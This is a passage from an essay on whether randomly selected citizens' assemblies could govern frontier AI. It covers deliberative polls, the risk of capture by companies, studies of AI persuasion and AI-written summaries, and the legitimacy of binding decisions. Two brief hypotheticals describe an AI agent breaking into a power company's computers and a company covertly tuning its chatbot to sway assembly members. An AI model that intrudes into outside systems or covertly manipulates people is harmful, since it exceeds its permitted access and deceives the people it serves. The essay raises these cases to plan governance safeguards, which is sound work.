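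Organisers could divide the members into five groups, brief each group separately and give each group one vote. If the briefings went wrong independently, the chance of a correct decision would rise to about 94%. Independent briefings would be hard to arrange for frontier AI, because many of the experts have worked at the same few companies and could easily share blind spots. Discussion also makes votes less independent, so it improves the result only if members correct one another's mistakes more often than they spread them.

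### Whether diversity beats ability

Landemore's case for giving power to ordinary citizens relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, a problem has several possible solutions, each with a score. Each problem solver can improve some solutions and gets stuck on others. The members of a group take turns until nobody can improve the result. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives this example:

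| Current solution | Score | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | moves to B | stuck | moves to B |
| B | 0.50 | stuck | moves to C | stuck |
| C | 0.75 | moves to D | stuck | stuck |
| D | 1.00 | finished | finished | finished |

If each starting point is equally likely, solver 1 scores 0.75 on average and the other two score 0.69 each. A hundred copies of solver 1 still score only 0.75, because they all get stuck at B. Solvers 2 and 3 together score 0.81, although each scores lower than solver 1 on its own. Hong and Page prove that, under their assumptions, a large enough random group almost certainly beats a group of the best individual performers.

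Romaniega objects that the result follows almost immediately from the assumptions. The group of top performers loses because it consists of identical copies of one solver, whereas 100 leading AI safety researchers would not all get stuck in the same place. The solvers also agree on how good each solution is, never make a solution worse, and always include someone who can improve an imperfect one. The random group therefore finds the perfect solution and agrees on it unanimously. Romaniega proves an opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity, using assumptions he considers more realistic. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had criticised the original theorem earlier. Other researchers published replies to her, and Landemore continued to use the theorem.

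The criticism seems right to me, both mathematically and politically. No theorem shows that 100 random citizens would judge AI better than 100 experts.

Experts would still not necessarily do best alone, since people with different experience get stuck on different parts of a problem. A teacher might notice that pupils will get round an age check by sharing an account, which an engineer could easily miss. This is a good reason to have citizens and experts work together, as assemblies already do.

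### What people learn in deliberative polls on AI

Most measurements of learning come from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. These polls survey participants before and after they receive balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups and question competing experts (*DeliberationBench*, 2026).

Meta has used this method for its Community Forums, working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the first forum on generative AI, held in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed online how chatbots should behave. The polling company YouGov had interviewed about 16,300 members of its survey panels, and a third were interested in taking part. Of those invited, 39% took part.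 A control group of 1,108 people answered the same two surveys as the participants but received no briefing and joined no discussions.

In November 2025, 319 Americans took part in another forum, on AI glasses and similar devices (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The table shows how many Americans answered similar questions correctly at the two forums.

| Question | 2023, before | 2023, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
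|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it means when AI hallucinates (makes things up) | 34% | 50% | 38% | 55% |
| How chatbots work (2023) or AI models learn (2025) | 30% | 37% | 40% | 47% |
| What data language models use | 20% | 24% | 12% | 13% |

Participants learned vocabulary much faster than they learned how the technology works. Without knowing how developers trained a chatbot, a person can decide whether it should admit to being a machine, but would struggle to judge a rule about training data. The researchers didn't compare participants' gains with the control group's, so some of the improvement may come from answering the same questions twice.

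### Which opinions moved

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead without a control group. In 2023, German participants became less willing to let chatbots seem as human as possible without telling the user. Their average rating fell by 0.69 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it also fell by 0.50 in the German control group, so the forum itself explains little or none of the change.

Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 proposals in each of the four countries. Participants' opinions changed significantly more or less than the control group's in 30 of these 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum did change some opinions, but most opinions barely moved. In one of the clearest changes, support for chatbots using past conversations without informing the user fell by 1.15 points in Brazil and 0.60 in the United States, relative to the control group.

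The changes in 2025 look larger. Opposition to AI glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. But the Stanford lab published a comparison with the control group only for opinions before the event, so it is unclear how much of these changes the discussion caused.

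Other forums covered AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In 2024, 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa broadly supported personalised AI with some limits, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies joined a forum with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to doing so if the user had to approve the final action. The distinction is sensible, but people might well have drawn it without any discussion.

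Learning about AI can also make people more supportive of it. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes a deliberative poll with a control group on using AI to place refugees, help people move from welfare into work, and make parole decisions. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses.

### Changed opinions and better opinions

None of these studies shows that participants' judgments improved. A control group can help establish that a forum changed people's minds, but a persuasive advertisement can change minds too. Among Americans at the 2023 forum, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54%. The forum may have corrected some unjustified fears, or its materials may have made AI seem more appealing than it is. At the 2025 forum, 20% of participants thought the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their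 group's opinions.

Researchers could test members' judgment more directly by asking them to predict something measurable, such as how many errors a county's new AI system will make in its first year, and checking the answers later. They could also plant a mistake in one expert's presentation to see whether members catch it, or give two separate panels the same question and compare their conclusions. Frequent disagreement between the panels would suggest that the result depended heavily on who was selected, though agreement wouldn't prove that they were right.

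The forums are also an imperfect guide to assemblies. Their participants had only a weekend, so assembly members who meet for longer might learn more. But the forums mostly dealt with products that people can easily imagine using, so they provide very little evidence about how well people would judge whether to pause frontier development.

### Four tasks that need different kinds of competence

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay, separates four tasks that people often group under AI governance.

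| Task | What it mainly requires | Suitable role for an assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values and acceptable risk | Weighing benefits and harms | Deliberate and decide |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | Specialist knowledge and speed | None |
| Choosing an emergency response | Quick decisions within legitimate limits | Set the limits in advance |
| Reviewing whether institutions acted properly | Comparing conduct with agreed standards | Judge afterwards |

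If an AI agent broke into a power company's computers, engineers would have to find out how it got in, and officials might have to decide within hours whether to shut the model down. A randomly selected assembly couldn't help with the investigation and would be too slow to make the shutdown decision. But it could have decided a year earlier how serious an incident must be to justify a shutdown, and it could examine afterwards whether the developer had reported the break-in promptly.

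This division is sensible, but values and facts are harder to separate than the table makes them look. Someone who would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster might reject a 1 in 100 chance. If experts disagree about which figure is right, members have to decide whom to believe, and the deliberative polls didn't test whether they can do that well. Reviewing an incident also requires technical evidence. Trial jurors face the same difficulty with forensic witnesses, but usually answer a narrower question.

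### Secret information

Some evidence about AI safety is dangerous to share. An assembly deciding whether a company may release a model might want to know exactly how the model helped testers design a pathogen. Anyone who leaked the details could help a terrorist. If each of 1,001 members independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

A panel of 12 members drawn from the assembly would reduce this to 1.2%. The 12 could inspect the evidence and tell the others whether it supported the experts' conclusions. However, a government would probably insist on security checks, which would exclude some people and make the chances of selection less equal.

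Members can often decide whether a risk is acceptable without seeing the dangerous details. They need to know how much the model improves an attacker's chance of success, but not which steps it helps with. This works only if they can trust the people who summarise the evidence. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle when members have to settle a technical dispute than when they have to decide how much risk to accept.

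### Months of preparation and models that keep changing

Snohomish County took about a year to get from the council's vote to the assembly's report, and AI can change a lot in that time. Meta's forum in October 2023 was about chatbots, and its results came out the following April. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) explains that the next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents because the technology had moved in that direction.

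Public opinion changes as well. Before the discussions began, 50% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38% in 2025. This difference is larger than the change in opinion during either forum, although the two samples contained different people. An assembly's conclusions could therefore become outdated even if the technology did not change.

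AI tools could save some time. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, suggests using them to translate discussions, check facts and summarise technical documents in plain language. But Weinberg warns that processing opinions faster can leave people less time to reflect, and that tailoring explanations to each participant could leave a group working from different facts.

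Replacing the members with simulations would save far more time, but it doesn't yet work well. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a test based on a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created AI agents from survey respondents' records and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the real panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

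Setting limits in advance works better in emergencies. An assembly could, for example, allow officials to suspend for up to 14 days any model that breaks into an outside computer system, provided they publish their reasons. Because a rule like this applies to what a model does rather than to a particular product, it can outlast several generations of models. It would still fail in situations nobody had foreseen, and officials would then have to improvise and justify their actions later.

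A standing panel could meet at short notice because the organisers wouldn't have to start recruiting when a new problem arose. If it had 300 members who each served for a year, with 100 replaced every four months, at least 200 would always have about four months of experience or more.

The main drawback is that fewer people can commit to a year than to a few weekends, so the volunteers would probably be even less typical of the public.

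Holding repeated sittings with new members requires less of each person. Stanford's lab planned another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. Asking some of the same questions each time would show which conclusions last and which depend on the latest products. But each new group has to learn the basics, and a weekend was not enough for most participants to learn how AI models work.

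## How randomly selected bodies can be captured

People with only a few days to learn an unfamiliar subject depend heavily on whoever teaches them. AI companies and governments could therefore influence an assembly without any allies among its members. Supporters of random selection nonetheless regard it as one of the best protections against powerful interests.

### Why a draw makes capture harder

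In *Ensuring Fair Value*, Scott summarises Guerrero's account of how powerful groups capture elected legislatures. Voters know too little to monitor their representatives, so politicians can often serve rich allies without being caught. Rich groups also influence who becomes a serious candidate and can reward politicians for changing their positions. A lottery has no candidates or campaigns, so members owe nobody for their seats. Scott argues that public funding for election campaigns would achieve less, because endorsements and media coverage would still favour well-connected people.

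Guerrero would replace a general parliament with many legislatures that each handle one subject, so that members have time to learn it. Because only a third of the members would be replaced each year, most would always have some experience. High pay would encourage people to accept a three-year term and might also make bribes less tempting. Guerrero also expects advertising to matter less, because adverts can make a candidate seem likeable but can't easily sway a randomly chosen member's vote on the details of a bill.

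The political theorist Samuel Bagg is sceptical about giving randomly selected people general power to make laws, but thinks they can be a useful check on elites, especially where officials have a conflict of interest. A randomly selected jury could decide whether an AI company had kept its safety promises. It would be harder to capture than a permanent committee, because the company wouldn't know whom to influence until the jurors were drawn.

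### What members could gain by selling out

Landa and Pevnick agree that a lottery would remove campaign donors, but expect rich groups to seek influence in other ways. An elected politician who serves a company at the voters' expense risks losing the next election. A member chosen by lot can't win another term however well they behave, and citizens have no formal way to punish them for a bad decision. An industry could become known for giving lucrative jobs to former members who had helped it. Nobody would have to make an explicit offer, so the arrangement would be very hard to prove.

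Giving assembly members power gives them a reason to study a question, but it also gives them influence they could sell. Landa and Pevnick cite evidence that people decide more selfishly when their vote is more likely to settle the result and nobody can hold them to account. They aren't reassured by the good behaviour of past mini-publics, because few people had much reason to corrupt bodies with so little power. The citizens' assembly in British Columbia did set the question for a referendum, but the question was about the voting system, and it was hard to tell in advance who would win or lose.

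Many members would probably behave honestly out of civic duty, but Landa and Pevnick think it unwise to rely on people turning down large rewards. Athens punished officials who abused their positions. If a modern assembly did the same, cautious people might refuse to serve and leave the seats to people who enjoy risk or fame. Quotas for age and education wouldn't correct that imbalance. Compulsory service would, but Landa and Pevnick compare it to *The Hunger Games* because it would limit people's freedom.

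Members would also resemble the public, so they should be reluctant to pass laws that most people hate. But holding office gives them interests that the public doesn't share. They could vote themselves generous pensions, or do a small industry a favour that few people would notice.

The prospect of a job at an AI company gives members less reason to favour it when the body is larger. Suppose that a company always hires five former members, and that each job is worth an extra €200,000. If everyone competes for the jobs, the prospect is worth about €91,000 to each member of a panel of 11, but only about €1,000 to each member of an assembly of 1,001. Explicit bribes are also riskier in a large group. If each person approached has a 10% chance of reporting it, a company that needs one vote has a 90% chance of not being reported, while a company that needs 50 votes has a 0.5% chance.

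Officials can capture a randomly selected body as well. New members would rely on civil servants to explain existing laws, and civil servants who disliked a decision could delay it until the members left. Longer terms would give members time to become independent of officials, but they would also give lobbyists more time to get to know the members. Landa and Pevnick think every design faces this trade-off.

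They conclude that randomly selected bodies should inform decisions, not make them. A deliberative poll can show politicians what people want once they understand an issue, help a minority challenge the majority's reasoning, and raise suspicion when a policy differs from both ordinary and informed opinion. The public should treat the results as useful but fallible evidence, because if everyone obeyed a body, there would be as much reason to capture it as if it had legal power.

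Giving an assembly only an advisory role reduces the reward for capturing it but doesn't remove it. Suppose a rule would cost a company €1 billion, and the government's decision has a 10% chance of depending on the assembly's advice. Controlling the assembly is worth up to €100 million to the company, compared with €1 billion if the assembly's decision were binding. But citizens' influence through the draw also falls by 90%.

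Landa and Pevnick's case for elections over random selection is also weaker when a decision affects the whole world. They show that a well-designed parliament has a safeguard that a randomly selected assembly lacks, but no parliament answers to everyone affected by frontier AI, and voters can't remove the executives of the companies that build it.

### Short terms and a narrow task

*Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (Owen and Smith, 2018) argues that sortition has historically resisted powerful interests only when combined with other rules. Athens drew 6,000 potential jurors a year, then used further lotteries to divide them into courts and assign each court a case. Courts usually had between 501 and 1,501 members and sat for one day, so a rich litigant had little time to bribe jurors.

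Their modern version would also start with a pool of about 6,000 people. Organisers would replace these people every year or two, draw assemblies of 150 to 300 from the pool, and assign each assembly an issue by lot. Few issues should need more than 25 days of meetings. A company that started before the assignment would have to befriend about 1,500 people in the pool to have 50 friends in a 200-person assembly.

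The second condition is a limited mandate. Owen and Smith want assemblies to examine proposals that others put to them, because choosing the agenda encourages members to form factions and trade support. Randomly selected members lack the parties that watch elected politicians' behaviour and make it harder for lobbyists to win politicians over individually.

In reply, Landa and Pevnick point out that these rules leave a lot of power with the permanent staff. A limited mandate also protects an assembly on AI only if someone trustworthy sets the agenda. If a company writes the question, even honest members can answer only that question.

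The voting rule affects how easily an outsider can block a proposal. In Snohomish County, a formal recommendation needed 24 of the 29 votes. If 26 members supported a restriction on AI, an opponent would have to win over only three of them to stop it. Owen and Smith describe a better rule from the student union at Leeds University, where a proposal passes with 75% support in a mini-public, fails below 25%, and otherwise goes to a binding referendum. With 26 of 29 members in favour, an opponent who changed five votes would only send the proposal to a referendum, and would have to change 19 to defeat it in the mini-public.

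### Ways into an assembly on AI

The sponsor usually gets the first chance to influence an assembly. Meta paid for forums about its own products, including one in 2022 on harassment in its virtual reality platform. According to Landemore, it ran that forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, which is much better than running it alone. There is no sign that Meta manipulated the discussions. But a company can choose a comfortable subject, such as how its chatbot should talk to users, and avoid asking whether it should release the chatbot at all.

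A company can also ignore the answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic were free to do with the public input they collected. Companies that keep this power have little need to influence the participants.

Whoever runs the meetings can narrow the question further, as the facilitators in Snohomish County did when they steered members away from data centres. The facilitators were probably trying to keep the assembly within the county's powers, but a facilitator working for a data centre company could have done the same thing.

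Experts can influence members by choosing which risks to discuss, even if everything they say is true. The introductory lecturer in Lausanne was a professor at the university that stood to gain from one of the assembly's proposals. An outside lecturer would have avoided any suspicion of influence, but organisers of an assembly on frontier AI may struggle to find someone with no ties to the leading companies.

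No AI company appears to have rewarded an assembly member with a job or money. This is weak evidence that members would resist such offers, since companies had little reason to influence assemblies that couldn't force them to do anything. Owen and Smith compare the danger of such rewards to jury tampering, which courts punish as a crime and, in some trials, guard against by keeping jurors away from the public.

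Landemore's plan for a global consultation would give AI companies several of these roles at once, because their chatbots would interview people and summarise the answers. She acknowledges that a single model's draft would come from an interested party. Using several models could help, because outsiders could check a record of where their drafts differed, but a few companies would still control all the models.

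### Chatbots as lobbyists

An AI company that openly argues its case to an assembly hasn't captured the assembly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But even honest persuasion can be a problem if one side has a much better persuader.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people who had strong reasons to do well, including champion debaters who could win up to £1,000. After conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, the AI had moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity.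 Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its claims didn't have to be true to persuade participants, because they were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

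In an assembly on AI, this gives an advantage to the companies that the assembly might restrict. A campaign group can use a commercial chatbot too, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. A developer could also keep its most persuasive model for itself.

Influencing people secretly is much harder than influencing them openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

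The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's success in experiments has carried over to the real world. But an assembly is unusually similar to an experiment, because organisers pay members to attend and listen. If organisers put a chatbot on every table, nearly everyone will talk to it.

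Suppose a panel of 100 supports a limit on AI development by 60 to 40. If the covert effect matched the study's, support would fall to 59. On a panel of 40, the effect would be less than half a vote. An AI company that secretly altered its chatbot for the members would risk a huge scandal for very little gain. If every member instead had an open conversation with a chatbot that opposed the limit, and support fell by 21 points, the panel would reject the limit by 61 to 39.

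The real effect would probably be smaller, because members also hear from opponents and from one another. The effect also fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, about eight of the 21 points would be left, and the panel would still narrowly support the limit. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, longer than most assemblies last.

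Telling a chatbot to be neutral may not be enough. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side changed people's opinions, while models that only gave information had no detectable effect. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations changed opinions even when the chatbot wasn't told to persuade. Organisers should therefore test the exact chatbot they plan to use and publish its instructions.

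### AI mediators and summaries

AI can also influence an assembly by writing down what its members think. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. Members of a small group each write their opinion, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided after using it.

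Using an AI system to summarize members' comments is a promising way to find the kind of compromise that lottery voting misses. But people can like a summary that omits an important objection, particularly if they never see the other members' original comments. The system looks for statements people will endorse and doesn't check whether they are true. Google, which developed the system, also makes frontier AI models, so an assembly that might regulate Google shouldn't rely on the system alone.

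The values of the underlying models are another possible source of bias. The Economist gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has measured moral beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981. The questions distinguish traditional from secular values, and concern for economic security from concern for personal freedom (extract in Why Evolution Is True, *More biases of AI models*, 2026). According to Landemore, some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey, and the models tended to express a narrower range of moral views than people around the world do.

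Using Chinese models alongside American ones might not solve this, since *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that American values persist in Chinese models. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-4 are far more positive than people about the creation of human-level AI. A model's summary of a debate about slowing down AI might therefore make the worried side sound weaker than it was.

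A model's answers to a survey are only indirect evidence of how it summarises other people's views. A model that gives secular answers might still report a religious argument accurately. Organisers could test this by giving the model invented discussions in which they know how many people hold each view, then checking which views its summaries leave out.

McKinney's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens' Assemblies* identifies eleven possible uses of AI in an assembly and recommends caution. Using AI to translate members' speech seems much safer than using it to decide which arguments go into the final report, because bilingual members can spot a bad translation, but nobody can easily notice the omission of an argument made in a room they weren't in.

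### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested protections against persuasive chatbots more rigorously than most older safeguards. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people before a conversation that a chatbot might try to persuade them and might present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48% across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. It made no significant difference whether the warning also identified the side the chatbot would argue for.

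Requiring chatbots to be accurate also helps. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could increase belief in conspiracy theories about as readily as they could reduce it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. But a chatbot can still mislead people by giving them only the facts that support one side.

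The evidence that shorter answers make an AI less persuasive is mixed. Slowing and shortening the AI's replies removed its advantage over trained debaters, but in *Just the Facts* (2026), roughly halving its words didn't detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. The results may differ because the first restriction removed more information. It cut factual claims by about two-thirds, from 37 to 12 per conversation, while the second cut them by only a third.

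The table matches each way into an assembly with a safeguard.

| Way in | Safeguard | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Money from several sources, held by an independent body | Independent organisers are common, but nobody has measured the effect on capture |
| The question | Let members change it, and publish who wrote it | Members chose their own issues in Lausanne, without a comparison group |
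| Experts | A board with opposing interests, and witnesses chosen by members | Balanced boards are common, but they can share blind spots |
| Facilitators | Draw them by lot from a trained pool | Proposed by Owen and Smith, with little direct evidence |
| Summary | Members approve the text and can add a dissent | Common, but approval doesn't show that a summary is complete |
| Jobs and money | Ban rewards from affected companies for several years, and declare all contacts | Similar rules exist for jurors and officials, but are largely untested in assemblies |
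| Persuasive chatbots | Warnings, accuracy rules and a delay before the vote | Randomised experiments support the first two, but not in assemblies |

Some of these safeguards have drawbacks. A ban on jobs at AI companies would discourage software engineers from serving, and might need to cover the companies' suppliers and investors to be effective. A delay before the vote gives the effects of persuasion time to fade, but it also gives lobbyists time to contact members and makes an already slow process slower.

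Organisers could test many of these safeguards the way companies test their computer security, by paying a team to attack a practice panel. The team might slip a misleading expert onto the programme, remove an unpopular argument from the summary or offer a member a well-paid job. If nobody noticed an attack, the organisers would know what to fix before giving a panel real power over AI companies.

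## Why people who were not drawn should accept the result

Suppose a world assembly of 1,000 adults is drawn fairly, hears from experts with opposing views, and faces no interference from companies. After months of study, 700 members vote for a two-year pause in frontier AI development. An engineer in Bangalore who loses a job because of the pause had no vote on it and can't remove the people who did. The engineer could reasonably ask why anyone should obey these 700 strangers.

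### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that giving an assembly this kind of power would make a political system less democratic, even if the assembly decided well. In her view, people govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws they live under as their own. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, grants that a random draw can mirror the public and that deliberation can filter out ill-informed opinions. Her objection is that the filter spoils the mirror:

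1. Before they meet, the members think much as the public does, because organisers drew them at random.
2. They then study the question for days, and many change their minds.
3. The rest of the public hasn't studied the question, so its opinions stay where they were.
4. The members' final view is therefore no longer the public's view, and may contradict it.
5. People outside the assembly didn't choose the members and can't remove them.
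6. So if the decision is binding, everyone else has to defer blindly.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) says people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. A voter who chooses between candidates by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows nothing about a subject can avoid doing so by following an organisation that shares their values. A person who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. An assembly that mirrors society contains both sides, so people can't assume its decision reflects their values. They could read the assembly's report to find out which side won, but then they would be relying on their own judgement.

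Supporters could reply that the public should obey the assembly because it makes better decisions. Lafont answers that this would be a reason to stop trying to make the assembly mirror the population. If only the quality of decisions matters, organisers might do better to add foreign experts or exclude citizens who are likely to be biased. It would also be a reason to let assemblies replace elections and referendums.

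Lafont and Urbinati, in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), extend the objection to lottocracy as a whole. *The Oasis and the Mirage*, by Pénigaud de Mourgues, summarises their book as arguing that a lottery doesn't make people political equals by giving them equal chances of imposing their will on everyone else. In an election, all voters choose between rival programmes, which limits what their representatives can do until the next election. Destri and Lever make a similar argument in *Égalité démocratique et tirage au sort*, that equality requires a say in how officials use power as well as a chance to hold it.

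### How blind the deference would be

Lafont claims that people outside an assembly have no more reason to think its majority shares their values than to think its minority does. This seems wrong for someone who doesn't know which side they would take. If a representative assembly splits 70–30, and the public would have split the same way after the same discussion, a randomly chosen person has a 70% chance of agreeing with the majority. With a 52–48 split, that chance is only 52%, barely better than a coin toss. People in a persistent minority can expect to disagree with the majority, so for them the assembly is a worse guide than a coin toss.

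Lafont accepts a similar argument about majority rule, agreeing that deferring to a majority isn't blind if someone believes majority rule will get them their way as often as possible. She adds that people probably care more about what they lose than how often they lose, which is a strong point for frontier AI.

The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that people with no time to study a referendum question could treat an assembly as a trusted guide and vote as it recommends. Lafont worries that their votes might raise support for a proposal from 65% to 80% and make it look far more popular than it is. This drawback is real but probably small, because people who don't study a question usually follow somebody's advice, and an assembly is a better guide than an advertisement.

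Another reply is to give the assembly less power. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) points out that if a randomly selected chamber shared power with an elected one, the public could scrutinise its bills before they became law. Lafont and Urbinati reject such mixed parliaments, but they support letting citizens propose laws and vote on them, with a mini-public choosing and amending the proposals before the vote. Pénigaud de Mourgues notes that this would also give a randomly selected body considerable power.

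Pénigaud de Mourgues also doubts that representing the range of public opinion (the "mirror") conflicts with selecting the best of it (the "filter"), since elected parliaments claim to do both. A randomly selected assembly's only claim to govern would be the public's consent, which it would have to earn by explaining its decisions. This is plausible if the public can refuse, but otherwise the assembly has much less reason to explain itself.

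Judges already make binding decisions without asking voters to approve them, and Lafont thinks a mini-public could share such a role without making the system less democratic. A jury that decided whether an AI company had kept its safety promises might therefore be acceptable to her, but an assembly that set the pace of AI development for everyone would not.

### Assemblies and referendums in Ireland

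Ireland avoids much of the problem by letting voters decide. Any change to its constitution needs a referendum, and several recent referendums followed the work of a mini-public. The first of these bodies, the Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, included politicians as well as randomly selected citizens, but later assemblies had no politicians as members.

| Referendum | View of the convention or assembly | Public vote |
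|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, 2015 | 79% in favour | 62% yes |
| Lower minimum age for presidents, 2015 | Narrowly in favour | 73% no |
| Allowing parliament to legalise abortion, 2018 | 64% for abortion without restriction as to reasons | 66% yes |
| Wider definition of the family, 2024 | In favour | 68% no |
| New clause on care, 2024 | In favour, with stronger wording | 74% no |

Irish voters decide for themselves whether to accept an assembly's proposals. On the same day in 2015, they accepted one of the convention's ideas and overwhelmingly rejected another. The 2024 results are harder to interpret. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support it. Some people may have voted no because they wanted the stronger version.

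Ireland's abortion vote is the best evidence that an assembly can show what an informed public would decide. But it is only one case, the assembly and the voters answered different questions, and public opinion may already have been moving that way. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) also cites a survey in which about a third of Irish voters had never heard of the assembly, so many voters can't have used it as a guide.

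A referendum also makes the rest of the country argue about the question, and Lafont thinks decisions last because of this. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed letting a commission oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians couldn't exploit public anger after a terrible crime. Lafont replies that politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty in Europe because most Europeans have firmly rejected it, whereas informing only a small group would leave everyone else open to manipulation. People who lost the abortion referendum had months to persuade their neighbours, and each of them had a vote.

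But voters can only decide what reaches the ballot. The Irish government never acted on a proposal for fixed parliamentary terms, for example.

### What people on the losing side think is fair

People who get the result they want tend to accept it however it came about, so Germann and colleagues studied how people judge results they oppose. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week, then described an imaginary decision that always went against the person's own view. They randomly varied whether parliament or a referendum made the decision, and whether an assembly had recommended the same result, recommended the opposite, or not been held. The table shows how fair people considered the process, on a scale from 0 to 10.

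| Who decided | No assembly | Assembly agreed with the decision | Assembly disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Referendum | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

When parliament followed an assembly, people who lost rated the process 1.2 points fairer than when parliament decided alone. They rated a referendum without an assembly higher still. People's willingness to accept the decision showed the same pattern, though the differences were smaller. On average, an assembly raised acceptance by 0.4 points and a referendum by 1.1.

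The benefits were mostly among people who distrust politicians, and didn't depend on how important people thought the issue was. That is mildly encouraging for AI, but a basic income is a much smaller matter than a technology that some people think could kill everyone.

People also care who the members are. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann, 2025) describes a similar experiment with 1,308 Irish residents, in which parliament always made the final decision. An assembly that closely matched the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 60% of a standard deviation. When people who had started out on the other side were overrepresented by five percentage points, both gains fell by about half. At 20 points, the gains disappeared.

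A five-point error is small. More than a third of the time, a simple draw of 100 people from an evenly divided public will be off by at least five points. Real assemblies have had larger biases without losing public support, but mainly because few people knew about them. If an assembly restricted AI companies, the companies would make sure the public heard about any such bias.

A study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, which Lafont discusses, found that people were more willing to accept an assembly's decision if they saw its members as similar to themselves, even after allowing for whether they liked the result. But they also wanted the assembly to include people from the opposing camp. Lafont takes this as a sign that the public doesn't expect an assembly's members to all agree.

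Neither Irish experiment gave an assembly the final say, so they can't show whether binding power would raise or lower acceptance. The high ratings for referendums suggest that people value having a vote themselves. Germann and colleagues describe public support for random selection as mixed in Belgium and Northern Ireland. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would accept an assembly's decision about AI. An experiment would be cheap to run and could compare an advisory assembly with a binding one, or a national assembly with a global one. As Lafont points out, it still couldn't settle whether people ought to accept the decision.

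### Authority without a world electorate

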